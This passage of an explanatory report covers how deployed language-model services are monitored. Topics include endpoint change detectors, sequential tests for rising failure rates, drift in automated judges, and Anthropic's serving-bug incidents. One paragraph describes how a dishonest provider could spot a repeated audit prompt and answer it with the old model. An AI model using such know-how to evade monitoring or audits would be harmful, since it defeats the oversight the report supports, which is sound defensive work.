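The shop also cannot predict from an AUC of 0.915 how many false alarms it will get, because that depends on the threshold it chooses. A threshold strict enough for hourly use will miss some of the smallest changes in the benchmark.

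### Changes at 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers for over four months, sending "x" every hour. They compared each endpoint's latest 24 responses with the 24 before. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

| Provider | Changes per endpoint-year | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Endpoint-years observed |
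|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 71 | 13.0 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All providers | 0.86 | 37 | 189 | 42.8 |

The 37 suspected changes affected 29 endpoints, or 15% of the total, even though the average endpoint was observed for less than three months. At that rate, a customer who relied on a year-old audit would often be using an endpoint that had since changed. The rates for single providers are much less certain. Crusoe's is based on one change, and OpenAI's observed rate is zero, but its true rate could be as high as about 0.4 a year if changes occur independently.

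All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, so renting one from a hosting company does not give a customer the stability of running it in-house.

No independent record shows which of these alarms were correct. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. The strict rule makes false alarms less likely, but it probably also missed small changes, so the true rate could be higher.

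OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models return log probabilities, so a fund using one of them could have run this check and found the approximate date of any sudden change. With audits a year apart, the fund could tell only that the change happened between one September and the next.

### Inputs on the border between two tokens

Many endpoints do not return log probabilities. For these, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) proposes B3IT, which relies on "border inputs", prompts for which two or more tokens tie for the highest score. A tiny change in the model can break the tie, and at a low temperature this greatly changes how likely each token is to come out.

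Suppose two tokens are tied, and an update raises the score of one by 0.02. Before the update, the server picked that token 50% of the time at every temperature. The table shows how often it picks that token after the update.

| Temperature | Probability after the update |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5% |
| 0.1 | 55.0% |
| 0.01 | 88.1% |
| 0.001 | Almost 100% |

At temperature 1, the shop would need tens of thousands of responses to notice the difference. At 0.001, a handful would do.

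The general result compares the signal from a change with the noise from random sampling. For two tokens with probabilities p and 1 − p, if an update changes the gap between their scores by a small amount δ, the squared signal-to-noise ratio per response is

SNR² = p(1 − p) · δ² / T².

If the top two tokens are tied, p(1 − p) stays at ¼ at any temperature, so SNR² quadruples each time the temperature is halved and grows without limit as T approaches zero. If one token is ahead, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially as the temperature falls, much faster than 1/T² grows, so SNR² goes to zero and small changes become undetectable. Border inputs, where the tokens are tied, are therefore far better detectors than ordinary prompts at temperatures near zero.

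Exact ties are fairly common in practice, although in theory they should almost never happen. Chauvin and colleagues attribute them to rounding and to the fluctuations in the scores.

B3IT has two stages. In the first, the tester sends many one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. If a prompt is equally likely to produce either of two answers, three attempts will show both 75% of the time. The tester then sends each selected prompt 50 times to record a baseline.

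In the second stage, the tester sends the selected prompts again and compares the answers. The researchers use five prompts with three responses each and average the differences from the baseline. Raising an alarm whenever a token appears in one period but not in the other would cause many false alarms, because three new responses to an evenly split prompt all agree a quarter of the time by chance. All five prompts would give unanimous answers by chance only about once in 1,000 checks.

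On an extended version of the TinyChange benchmark with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90 with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The best alternative that uses only text, a low-temperature version of Model Equality Testing, reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. B3IT's AUC was 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning, the smallest fine-tuning change in the benchmark.

The researchers also searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. Using 1,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input on 73% of the endpoints. With 2,000 prompts, and including models that reason before they answer, the share rose to 78%. The search covered only endpoints with an average price of up to $0.50 per million tokens, so the share could differ for more expensive models. Whether border inputs are found can also depend on the provider.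 In an earlier search, the researchers found them for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own endpoint but not on Amazon's.

The monitoring ran once a day for 23 days on 53 of the 131 endpoints from the earlier search and found lasting changes at eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these, in which the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion. The eight changes amount to about 2.4 per endpoint-year, compared with 0.86 in the log-probability study, but the two studies used different endpoints, dates and rules for counting a change.

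### Methods that compare longer samples

Model Equality Testing works on any endpoint that returns text, but its sensitivity is limited. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tested it on smaller models after quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save money. The chance of detection stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%. At the customary 5% significance level, the test would raise alarms 5% of the time even if the model had not changed. The study also found large differences between copies of the same model running on different serving software.

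Testers can detect changes better if they can run a copy of the model on their own machine. *DiFR* (2025) describes a rank-based test that compares each response from the endpoint with about 100 from the copy. The test needs the copy's internal scores, so it works only for models whose weights are available.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that tests a model with a fixed set of ordinary-language prompts. It sends 800 short requests, converts the responses into vectors and measures their distance from the baseline vectors. It combines the evidence from successive checks using e-values, a statistical tool that lets a tester look at the results after every check without increasing false alarms. After an alarm, the latest set of vectors becomes the new baseline.

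In controlled trials with hourly checks, Stability Monitor detected a new model family, a new version, new serving software and quantization at the next fingerprint. It needed 18 fingerprints to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The trials cover only a few examples of each change, and the paper gives no false-alarm rate.

Fingerprinting uses the same prompts for every endpoint, so a tester can compare providers and keep one continuous record. Border inputs rarely carry over between models, so a B3IT tester has to search for new ones after a major change, which costs about half a cent per endpoint. Fingerprints cost more. At the GPT-4.1 prices above, taking one every four hours would cost about $160 a year if each request used ten input and five output tokens.

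Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler kind of fingerprint on 16 recent models in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* A relay is a company that resells access to other providers' models, and it might secretly substitute a cheaper one. The auditor sends the relay prompts that ask for a choice from a short list, such as letters, numbers or colours, because models differ in which items they pick most often. The auditor sends each of five prompts 50 times, for 250 requests in total, and uses a chi-squared test to compare the answers with a stored reference.

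For the four models in the cost analysis, each audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and over 99.5% of decisions were correct. But the average includes 15 substitutes for every unchanged model, so it would still be 99.5% if the false-alarm rate were 8%. Replacing a whole model is also a much larger change than most of those in TinyChange.

In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) told language models apart by comparing features of their prose, such as emotional tone and range of vocabulary. But they generated 2,000 fictional reviews from each OpenAI model, along with news stories and tweets, which is too much text for an hourly check.

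| Method | What the tester needs | Requests per check | Cost of hourly checks per year | Evidence of sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities | 10 | About $1.40 | Detects one step of fine-tuning |
| B3IT | First output token and a low temperature setting | 15 | $2.20 | AUC of 0.87 for one step of fine-tuning |
| Model Equality Testing | Output text | Depends on the version | $67 for the low-temperature version | AUC of 0.88 on TinyChange |
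| Stability Monitor | Output text | 800 | About $630 (rough estimate) | Detects quantization at once, a small temperature change after 18 checks |
| Choices from short lists | Output text and a stored reference | 250 | $26 to $420 | Detects replacement by another model |

For the refund shop, log-probability tracking is the best choice if the shop's endpoint supports it, and B3IT is the next best. Stability Monitor's longer record of behaviour may justify its cost for an organisation that wants to compare several providers.

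### Changes that the detectors miss

Most endpoints do not support log-probability tracking. Chauvin and colleagues tried 813 endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to models from many providers. They received valid responses from 710, of which 164 (23%) returned log probabilities. Providers can also change what they allow. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 requests made through OpenRouter, but not for those made through its own service. That would raise the annual cost of sending one request an hour from $0.14 to about $1.70.

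All the methods in the TinyChange comparison had trouble detecting low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights unchanged. In one of the test models, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. A small change in the weights could still matter to users, so the shop can't assume that a change too small to detect is harmless.

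Some changes do not affect the response to "x". A provider might shorten long answers at busy times without changing the first token. A new safety filter that blocks only certain requests would probably let "x" through, so a one-letter test might well have missed the change when Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 with a new filter and the same weights. The shop can reduce this risk by adding a few prompts that resemble its customers' questions.

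A provider could also recognise the test, since the same one-letter prompt every hour is easy to spot. A dishonest provider could then send that prompt to the old model or return stored probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues argue that being caught doing this would damage a provider's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. Testers can make evasion harder, though not impossible, by varying their prompts. Prompts of up to 33 tokens worked about as well as a single letter and would still cost less than $1 a year at one request an hour. Miao and colleagues leave the problem of relays that recognise audit requests to future work.

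### What an alarm means

An alarm shows that the responses have changed, but not why or whether it matters. In December 2025, Stability Monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The log-probability study detected a change at Chutes that was probably a superficial difference in how the service converted tokens to text, because the probabilities had stayed the same. Some endpoints are also constantly unstable. In November 2025, nearly every fingerprint of the Kimi-K2 model at the provider DeepInfra set off an alarm, while the endpoint of Moonshot, the model's developer, set off none.

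The size of the statistical signal is a poor guide to how much a change matters. Miao and colleagues changed only the settings or instructions of four models. An instruction to answer in lowercase or in a particular data format set off an alarm in at least 99% of audits of DeepSeek's model. But some changes the researchers classed as large, a category that includes new personas and long added contexts, never set off an alarm for that model or for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

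An alarm should therefore lead to tests for harm. If the refund shop's tracker goes off, the shop can run its stored tasks to check whether the agent now pays more forbidden refunds. If the results are within the limits, the shop can record a new baseline for the tracker and keep using the agent.

These detectors also give no alert when only the users change. In the earlier customer-service example, a log-probability tracker would have shown no change while harder questions doubled the failure rate.

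## Detecting that failures have become more frequent

The refund shop cannot use endpoint trackers to find out whether its agent is failing more often. To detect a rise in failures from any cause, the shop has to keep grading conversations and decide when failures are too frequent to be due to chance.

Suppose the shop tolerates forbidden refunds in 1% of its test conversations and wants to know if the rate has risen to 2%.

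### Why a daily test misleads

An ordinary significance test assumes that the tester chooses a sample size, collects the sample and tests it once. A team that runs such a test at the 5% level on a new sample every day should expect about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05) if nothing changes.

Daily samples are also too small to detect much. If the shop grades 33 conversations a day and raises an alarm whenever two or more fail, the alarm goes off on 4.3% of days when the failure rate is 1% and on only 14% of days when it is 2%. The test is weak because it uses only that day's results.

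The shop could instead add each day's results to a growing sample and retest the whole sample. But every new test is another chance for a false alarm. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) simulated a standard confidence bound designed for a 10% error rate. The error rate stayed within 10% when they computed the bound once, but quickly exceeded it when they updated the bound with each new observation. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) applied a test with a 5% false-alarm rate to a moving window of recent results and repeated it after every new result. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed.

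To keep the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%, the shop could run each daily test at a stricter significance level of 0.05/365, or about 0.014%. This is stricter than necessary for a growing sample, because the correction treats each test as a separate chance of error even though Monday's and Tuesday's samples are nearly identical. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that such corrections greatly reduce statistical power.

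### A test that the shop can check after every run

A sequential test stays valid however often the tester looks at it. One kind treats monitoring as a series of bets against the claim that the failure rate is at most r₀. Let Lᵢ be 1 if run i fails and 0 if it passes. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and after t runs has

Wₜ = (1 + b(L₁ − r₀)) × (1 + b(L₂ − r₀)) × … × (1 + b(Lₜ − r₀)).

Here b is the size of the bet, which must be between 0 and 1/r₀ so that W never becomes negative. The tester can change b from run to run but must choose it before seeing that run's result. The tester raises an alarm when W reaches 1/a, where a is the acceptable probability of a false alarm.

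If the failure rate is exactly r₀, each factor averages 1 + b(r₀ − r₀) = 1. If the rate is lower, the average is at most 1. So W cannot grow on average while failures stay within the limit. Suppose the tester stops as soon as W reaches 1/a. If this happened with a probability greater than a, the average of W would exceed a × 1/a = 1, which is impossible. The probability of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most a, even if monitoring never ends. This is Ville's inequality.

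For the shop, r₀ is 1% and a is 5%, so the alarm threshold is 1/0.05 = 20. With b = 1/0.99, or about 1.01, each failure doubles W and each pass multiplies it by about 0.99. In a typical 100 runs at a 1% failure rate, W doubles once and shrinks 99 times, ending about 27% lower than it started. At a 2% failure rate, it doubles twice and shrinks 98 times, ending about 48% higher.

At a 2% failure rate, the logarithm of W grows on average by 0.02 × ln 2 + 0.98 × ln 0.9899 = 0.0039 per run. Dividing ln 20, about 3.0, by this growth gives an estimate of about 765 graded runs before the alarm. The exact average is closer to 830, because the last failure usually takes W past 20.

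A single fixed test needs about 790 runs for an 80% chance of detecting the same increase. The sequential test needs about as many runs on average, but the shop can check it at any time and will eventually detect a lasting increase to 2%. It can also raise an alarm much sooner, for example after five failures in the first 51 runs.

The table shows the average for each true failure rate if the tester chooses the best bet for that rate. The actual averages are up to a fifth longer because W overshoots the threshold.

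| True failure rate | Effect of each failure on W | Average runs until an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3% | × 1.3 | 7,200 |
| 2% | × 2 | 765 |
| 3% | × 3 | 230 |
| 5% | × 5 | 73 |

In practice, the tester does not know the new rate, and betting too much can prevent the test from detecting a small increase. With a bet that doubles W at each failure, W tends to shrink whenever the true rate is below about 1.44%. If the rate rose to 1.3%, the shop might never get an alarm. Timans, Verma and colleagues therefore adjust the bet after each observation, using the average and spread of the earlier results (*On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, 2025).

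The guarantee also requires the chance of failure on each run to be at most r₀, given everything that happened before. The shop can meet this condition by drawing each task at random from its full list. If it always started with the hardest tasks, their failures could set off an alarm even though the agent had not changed.

### Changes that come late

The test detects an increase in failures more slowly after a long period without problems. After 1,000 runs at a failure rate of 1%, W has typically fallen to about 0.04. If the rate then doubles, W must first recover from this decline, so the alarm comes about 1,560 runs after the change instead of 765. Timans and colleagues likewise show that the worst-case delay grows with the time before the change.

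The shop can avoid this by starting a new test at every run and raising an alarm when any test reaches the threshold. The CUSUM procedure from 1954 does the same thing more simply by resetting W to 1 whenever it falls below 1. But with endless restarts, a false alarm will happen eventually, so the tester can only limit how often false alarms occur. Podkopaev and Ramdas explain that the average number of runs before a false alarm is at least 1/a.

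At a = 5%, that guarantees an average of only 20 runs before a false alarm, which is useless. The shop might choose a = 1/20,000 instead. If it grades 1,000 conversations a month, a false alarm should then take at least 20 months on average. Detecting a doubled failure rate takes at most about 2,600 runs on average, whenever the change happens.

### Harmful and harmless shifts

The example treats the tolerated rate as known, but the shop would usually set it relative to a baseline measured on a limited sample. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for the uncertainty in that measurement. They calculate an upper bound on the original error rate from labelled baseline cases, meaning cases with known correct answers. As new labelled cases arrive, they calculate a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment, and they raise an alarm when it exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance.

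This method allows any kind of distribution shift, even if the new cases keep changing. It requires independent cases, labels for at least some of them, a limit on how large a single error can be, and a good baseline. In one of the simulations, 1,000 baseline cases left a margin of about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. With that margin, the method would miss a 1-point increase, although the margin would be smaller for failures as rare as the shop's.

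In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a model on clean images of handwritten digits and then gave it distorted ones, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Only moving the digit within the image consistently led to an alarm, though that distortion would arguably bother a person least. In another experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the thickest consistently did harm. An alarm for every visible change in the images would usually have been unnecessary.

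An average over the whole period since deployment reacts slowly to a late change. If the failure rate is 1% for the first 1,000 runs and then rises to 2%, the average takes another 1,000 runs to reach 1.5%. Timans and colleagues instead test whether the failure rate at any point has exceeded the limit. Their method does not require independent observations, but it needs a label after every prediction.

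One study compared detection methods on satellite images. Its classifier had learned to recognise land use from 11 years of images and then classified images from the next five. The tolerated error rate was 10%. Errors became slightly less frequent in the second year and then much more frequent. Comparing the measured average error rate with the limit led to some premature alarms. Of the methods with a false-alarm guarantee, the betting test had the shortest delays. Using only recent observations can shorten delays further, but it increases the risk of false alarms.

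In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) applied a sequential test to language models' toxicity and translation quality. The test has an adjustable tolerance and detected changes with a few hundred prompts. For the refund shop, a comparable test would have to score forbidden refunds, since a change in tone or length could otherwise trigger it.

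### Conformal test martingales

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value, such as W when the failure rate is exactly r₀. Conformal test martingales use the same betting idea to check whether new cases look like the old ones. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) uses them to decide when a model needs retraining.

Suppose a system predicts households' medical spending. The tester measures how unusual each case is, for example by the gap between the predicted and actual amounts. When a new case arrives, the tester ranks its gap among all the gaps so far. The p-value is roughly the share of gaps at least as large as the new one, with ties broken at random. If the new gap is larger than all 99 earlier ones, the p-value is between 0 and 0.01.

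If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally likely, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The tester can bet on unusually large gaps by multiplying the stake by 1.5 − p after each case. A p-value of 0.01 raises the stake by 49%, and one of 0.9 cuts it by 40%. The factor averages 1 if the p-values are evenly spread, so a large stake is evidence that something has changed. If the tester raises an alarm only when the stake reaches 100 times its starting value, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1%.

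A false alarm here means an alarm raised when the cases are exchangeable. The martingale can also raise an alarm when more young adults with predictable spending join, even though the system's predictions may become more accurate. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses weighted p-values to reduce such alarms. If young adults have become twice as common, the method gives earlier young adults about twice as much weight in the ranking. A second model estimates the weights by learning to tell old inputs from new ones. The weighted test raises an alarm if the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed or if the weights do not capture the change in the inputs.

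Prinster and colleagues compared how long different tests took to detect harmful concept drift on three datasets. The table gives the average number of observations between the change and the alarm. Each test had at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm when run without restarts, and averaged at least 20,000 observations between false alarms when run with them.

| Dataset | Weighted conformal test | Podkopaev and Ramdas's test | Conformal test with restarts | Podkopaev and Ramdas's test with restarts |
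|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Without restarts, the conformal test was more than three times as fast as Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. With restarts, it was clearly faster only for superconductors, but it needed much less computing time. Its task is also easier, because it detects any unexplained change in the pattern of errors, while their test has to establish that the error rate has risen. A shop that wants to act only on rises of at least 1 point needs a test that tolerates smaller ones.

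The guarantees of conformal tests depend on some technical conditions. Earlier versions of *WATCH* left out the condition that a new case may depend on which cases came before, but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues corrected the theorem and say that their experiments are unaffected. The condition could fail for a chatbot if each user's question depends on the latest answer. *Testing exchangeability* (2021) notes that the betting guarantee covers only stopping rules that use the p-values themselves. If a tester stops because of a customer complaint, the stake at that moment is less reliable as evidence.

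### Why monitoring inputs is not enough

A monitor that checks only inputs can raise an alarm when nothing is wrong. Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of people in the medical spending data after the 500th of 3,000 test cases. Each person's actual spending fell within the system's predicted range at least as often as before. The standard conformal test still raised an alarm, but the weighted one did not. The same happened with photographs when fewer than half had a slight change in brightness.

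An input monitor can also miss a decline in a system's performance. In another experiment, Prinster and colleagues changed how people's characteristics related to their spending but kept the mix of people the same. The weighted test raised an alarm, but the input monitor showed little sign of a change. Similarly, if the shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14, customers may write the same messages as before while the agent keeps paying refunds under the old rule.

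The two monitors are more useful together. *WATCH* interprets their alarms as follows.

| Input monitor | Weighted test | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | A change in inputs that the system can handle |
| Alarm | Alarm | A change in inputs that is too large to adjust for |
| No alarm | Alarm | Concept drift |

This diagnosis assumes that the system stays the same. If the system is based on a hosted model, the last row could also mean that the provider has changed the model, which an endpoint test could help check. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that other parts of a system can drift too, so a third alarm would narrow down the cause but not settle it.

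### Late and missing labels

Labels often arrive too late to be useful or never arrive at all. Suppose the shop monitors real conversations and learns of a wrongly refused refund only when the customer complains 30 days later. If it needs 765 results and receives 33 a day, the alarm comes about 53 days after the change instead of 23. A lender never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) points out that many early methods can't be used in practice because labels are usually missing at the time of detection.

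In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replace the missing labels with estimates. A second model, trained on old labelled cases, predicts the size of the first model's error. Its predictions don't have to be very accurate, as long as they are usually higher for cases with large errors. The researchers flag cases whose predicted error is above a chosen threshold and monitor the share of cases flagged. The false-alarm guarantee holds only if wrongly flagged harmless cases make up no larger a share of all cases than they did at the baseline. A tester can't check this in use without labels.

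A test of the method used US census data, with a separate model for each state that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Each model was trained on 2014 data and then applied to data from other states and later years. The method detected 48% of harmful shifts, on average about 430 observations after they began, and about 2% of its alarms were false. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test, applied directly to the estimated errors, detected only 1% of harmful shifts.

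So even the better method missed about half of the harmful shifts. It is also unlikely to detect pure concept drift, because its estimates depend only on the inputs. If the refund period changes but the messages do not, the share of flagged conversations stays the same.

A few labels help with this problem. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, have a model label many cases and use a small number of true labels to correct its mistakes. In the simplest version,

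estimated failure rate = model's rate on the unlabelled cases + (true rate − model's rate) on the labelled cases.

Suppose the shop's automated judge flags 4.7% of 10,000 conversations. People check another 500, chosen at random, and find failures in 2.4% of them, while the judge flags 5.0% of the same 500. The corrected estimate is 4.7% + (2.4% − 5.0%) = 2.1%. This estimate is right on average even if the judge is poor, but a better judge makes it more precise. The conversations people check have to be a random sample of current ones, so the shop could not use only those that customers complained about.

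Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small language model that answered questions, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. After step 200, they gave it harder questions, and its average error rate passed the limit at step 280. Their method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about step 530 for a test that used only the true labels. When a stronger model labelled the unlabelled cases, the alarm came at about step 450. In an image experiment, a method that used no labels never raised an alarm during the test, even though the error rate had passed the limit. Extra model labels therefore saved some time, but the few true labels mattered more. Most of the experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so a stricter monitor would take longer.

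### When the grader drifts

A rise in the measured failure rate may also come from a change in the automated judge. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that upgrading a judge within the same model family shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale. Re-marking 20 stored essays revealed four of the five shifts in the study. Averaging several marks from the same judge made the scores more stable but no more accurate.

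Detecting smaller shifts requires more stored cases. In Li's method, the current judge re-marks an anchor item, which people have already marked, at regular intervals. A sequential test tracks the gap between the judge's marks and the human ones. The system under test never sees the anchors, so a change in that system cannot affect the gap. A lasting change in the gap therefore suggests that the judge has changed.

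Li simulated replacing one Gemini judge with another, which changed average scores by at most about 7% of the scale. The table shows how often the anchors revealed the change in 60 simulated streams of each kind of text.

| Anchors | Share re-marked | Detected for assistants' answers | Detected for summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | One per 20 new items | 7% | 7% |
| 150 | One per 8 new items | 62% | 38% |
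| 200 | One per 5 new items | 100% | 83% |

Even with 200 anchors, the typical detection delay was about 500 new items. This setup cost about 64% as much as having the stronger judge mark every item, while a cheaper one cost 21% as much but missed most declines in the system's quality.

A stricter judge also makes the system appear to get worse, so both the anchor test and the system test can raise an alarm. Li's rule attributes the change to the judge if the anchor alarm comes before the system alarm or within a set number of items after it. In a test with a much stricter judge and only 50 anchors, the system alarm usually came first, and the rule wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 streams. With 200 anchors and a waiting period of 300 items, the rule correctly identified a real change to a stricter prompt in 110 of 120 streams.

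Half of those 120 streams also contained a real decline in the system. When the judge and the system both change, the rule flags only the judge, so the shop has to check the agent again after correcting the judge. All the streams in Li's single-author study come from two datasets, so the delays could differ elsewhere.

The right correction depends on how the judge has changed. According to *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), the shop can adjust the new scores by a constant only if they have all shifted by the same amount. If the new judge ranks conversations differently, the shop should have it rescore the old ones. If its scores no longer separate good conversations from bad ones, the shop should not use it.

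Stored anchors can't reveal a problem that *PromptOps* (2026) calls judge drift, in which an unchanged judge agrees less with people because the cases have changed. The shop's judge might be reliable on refunds for clothes but not on refunds for concert tickets, which the shop has just begun to sell. The old anchors include no ticket refunds, so the judge's results on the anchors stay the same. To detect judge drift, people have to mark a random sample of current conversations, which would also supply the labels for Zhang and colleagues' method. Rewriting the judge's prompt may fix its mistakes on new cases but cause others on old ones, so the shop should then rerun the old anchors.

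### Many metrics and small groups

The 5% limit on the chance of a false alarm applies to a single test. If the shop monitors 20 unrelated metrics, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 64%. To bring the total back to 5%, it can limit each metric to a 0.25% chance by raising its alarm threshold from 20 to 400. If every run counts towards every metric, this doubles the number of runs needed to detect a doubled failure rate, from about 765 to 1,530, because ln 400 is twice ln 20.

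Overall failure rates can hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose 5% of customers write in a particular dialect, and the agent's failure rate rises from 1% to 5% for them but stays at 1% for everyone else. The overall rate rises only to 1.2%. Even with the best bet, a test on all conversations would need about 15,800 conversations on average to detect this. A test on the dialect speakers alone would need about 73 of their conversations, or about 1,450 conversations in total. If the shop tested 20 groups and corrected for the multiple tests, it would still need only about 2,900.

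Li found the same effect in a simulation. When a mild decline affected only one topic, a test on all topics together never detected it at any of three sampling rates, while separate tests for each topic did.

But separate tests are of little use for a group that rarely appears. If the shop gets only two conversations a week from dialect speakers, collecting 73 takes about eight months, and correcting for tests on 20 groups doubles that. In its testbed, the shop can simulate as many of these customers as it needs, though they may not behave like the real ones. In live traffic, it can have people check every conversation from the group instead of a sample, but it can't make new ones arrive faster.

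## What monitoring caught and missed in deployed systems

The argument for continuous validation assumes that repeated tests can detect harmful changes without too many false alarms. Researchers running an experiment choose the change and know when it happens, but in a deployed system several changes may overlap, and the organisation may learn of them only from their effects. Companies and hospitals have described a few such events in detail, and in most of them complaints from users or staff did more than automated tests to reveal the problem.

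### Anthropic's serving bugs in 2025

In August and September 2025, three bugs on Anthropic's servers made some answers from its Claude models worse, a case of version drift. The dates in the table come from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

| Bug | Start | What went wrong | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 5 August | Some short requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for very long inputs | 4 September |
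| Output corruption | 25 August | Some servers occasionally produced tokens that made no sense, such as Thai characters in an English answer | 2 September |
| Token selection | 25 or 26 August (the postmortem gives both) | A shortcut for finding the likeliest tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

The routing bug lasted longest and initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first one, so some users got many bad answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong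 type of server.

Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, tracked performance metrics, made spot checks and released changes to a small group first. Anthropic says these evaluations missed the decline users were reporting, partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake and completes the task. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, which made the bugs harder to reproduce.

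Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, about three weeks after the routing bug began. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with that day's change in traffic. On 9 September, five weeks after the routing bug began, a notice quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025) gave customers the bug's dates. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident log, records that the company had identified the causes by 12 September.

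An annual audit on a random day would have had about an 8% chance of falling within the 30 days before the routing fix. Even then it would probably have missed the bug. Suppose a model fails 20% of benchmark tasks on the right servers and 40% on the wrong ones, with one request per task. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, the overall failure rate rises from 20% to 20.16%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the 5% significance level, a tester would need about 980,000 tasks in each of two runs. When misrouting peaked at 16% of requests, the failure rate would have been 23.2%, and about 2,600 tasks per run would have been enough.

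Running the same benchmark every day would therefore have helped little before 29 August. A customer with an endpoint detector would also have struggled to detect the problem. B3IT, the method based on border inputs, sends 15 requests per check. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, only about one check in nine would have included a misrouted request, and usually just one.

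Anthropic could have found the bug more easily by testing each group of servers separately, so that good answers from one group could not hide bad answers from another. Counting the short requests that reached the long-input servers would have been even simpler, since it requires no judgement of answer quality, but someone would have had to anticipate that requests might be misrouted.

After the incident, Anthropic added a test for unexpected characters to its deployment process and developed evaluations that distinguish working servers from broken ones more reliably. It also said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, where the routing bug had occurred.

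### Changes to Claude Code in 2026

Users complained about Claude again in spring 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported on the complaints on 14 April, and Anthropic published its explanation on 23 April. This time the API, through which customers call the models directly, was unaffected. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to three changes in the software around the models:

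- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which determines how long a model works on a problem before it answers. It reversed the change on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it introduced a way to save money by deleting old reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made the software delete reasoning on every later turn as well, so the model became forgetful and repeated itself. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
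- On 16 April, it told the models in the system prompt to keep their answers short. This made their code worse, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

In Anthropic's tests, lower effort had produced slightly worse results with much shorter waiting times for most tasks. The company judged the time saved to be worth the lower quality, but users disagreed. More testing would not have settled this, because the dispute was about how much quality to give up for speed.

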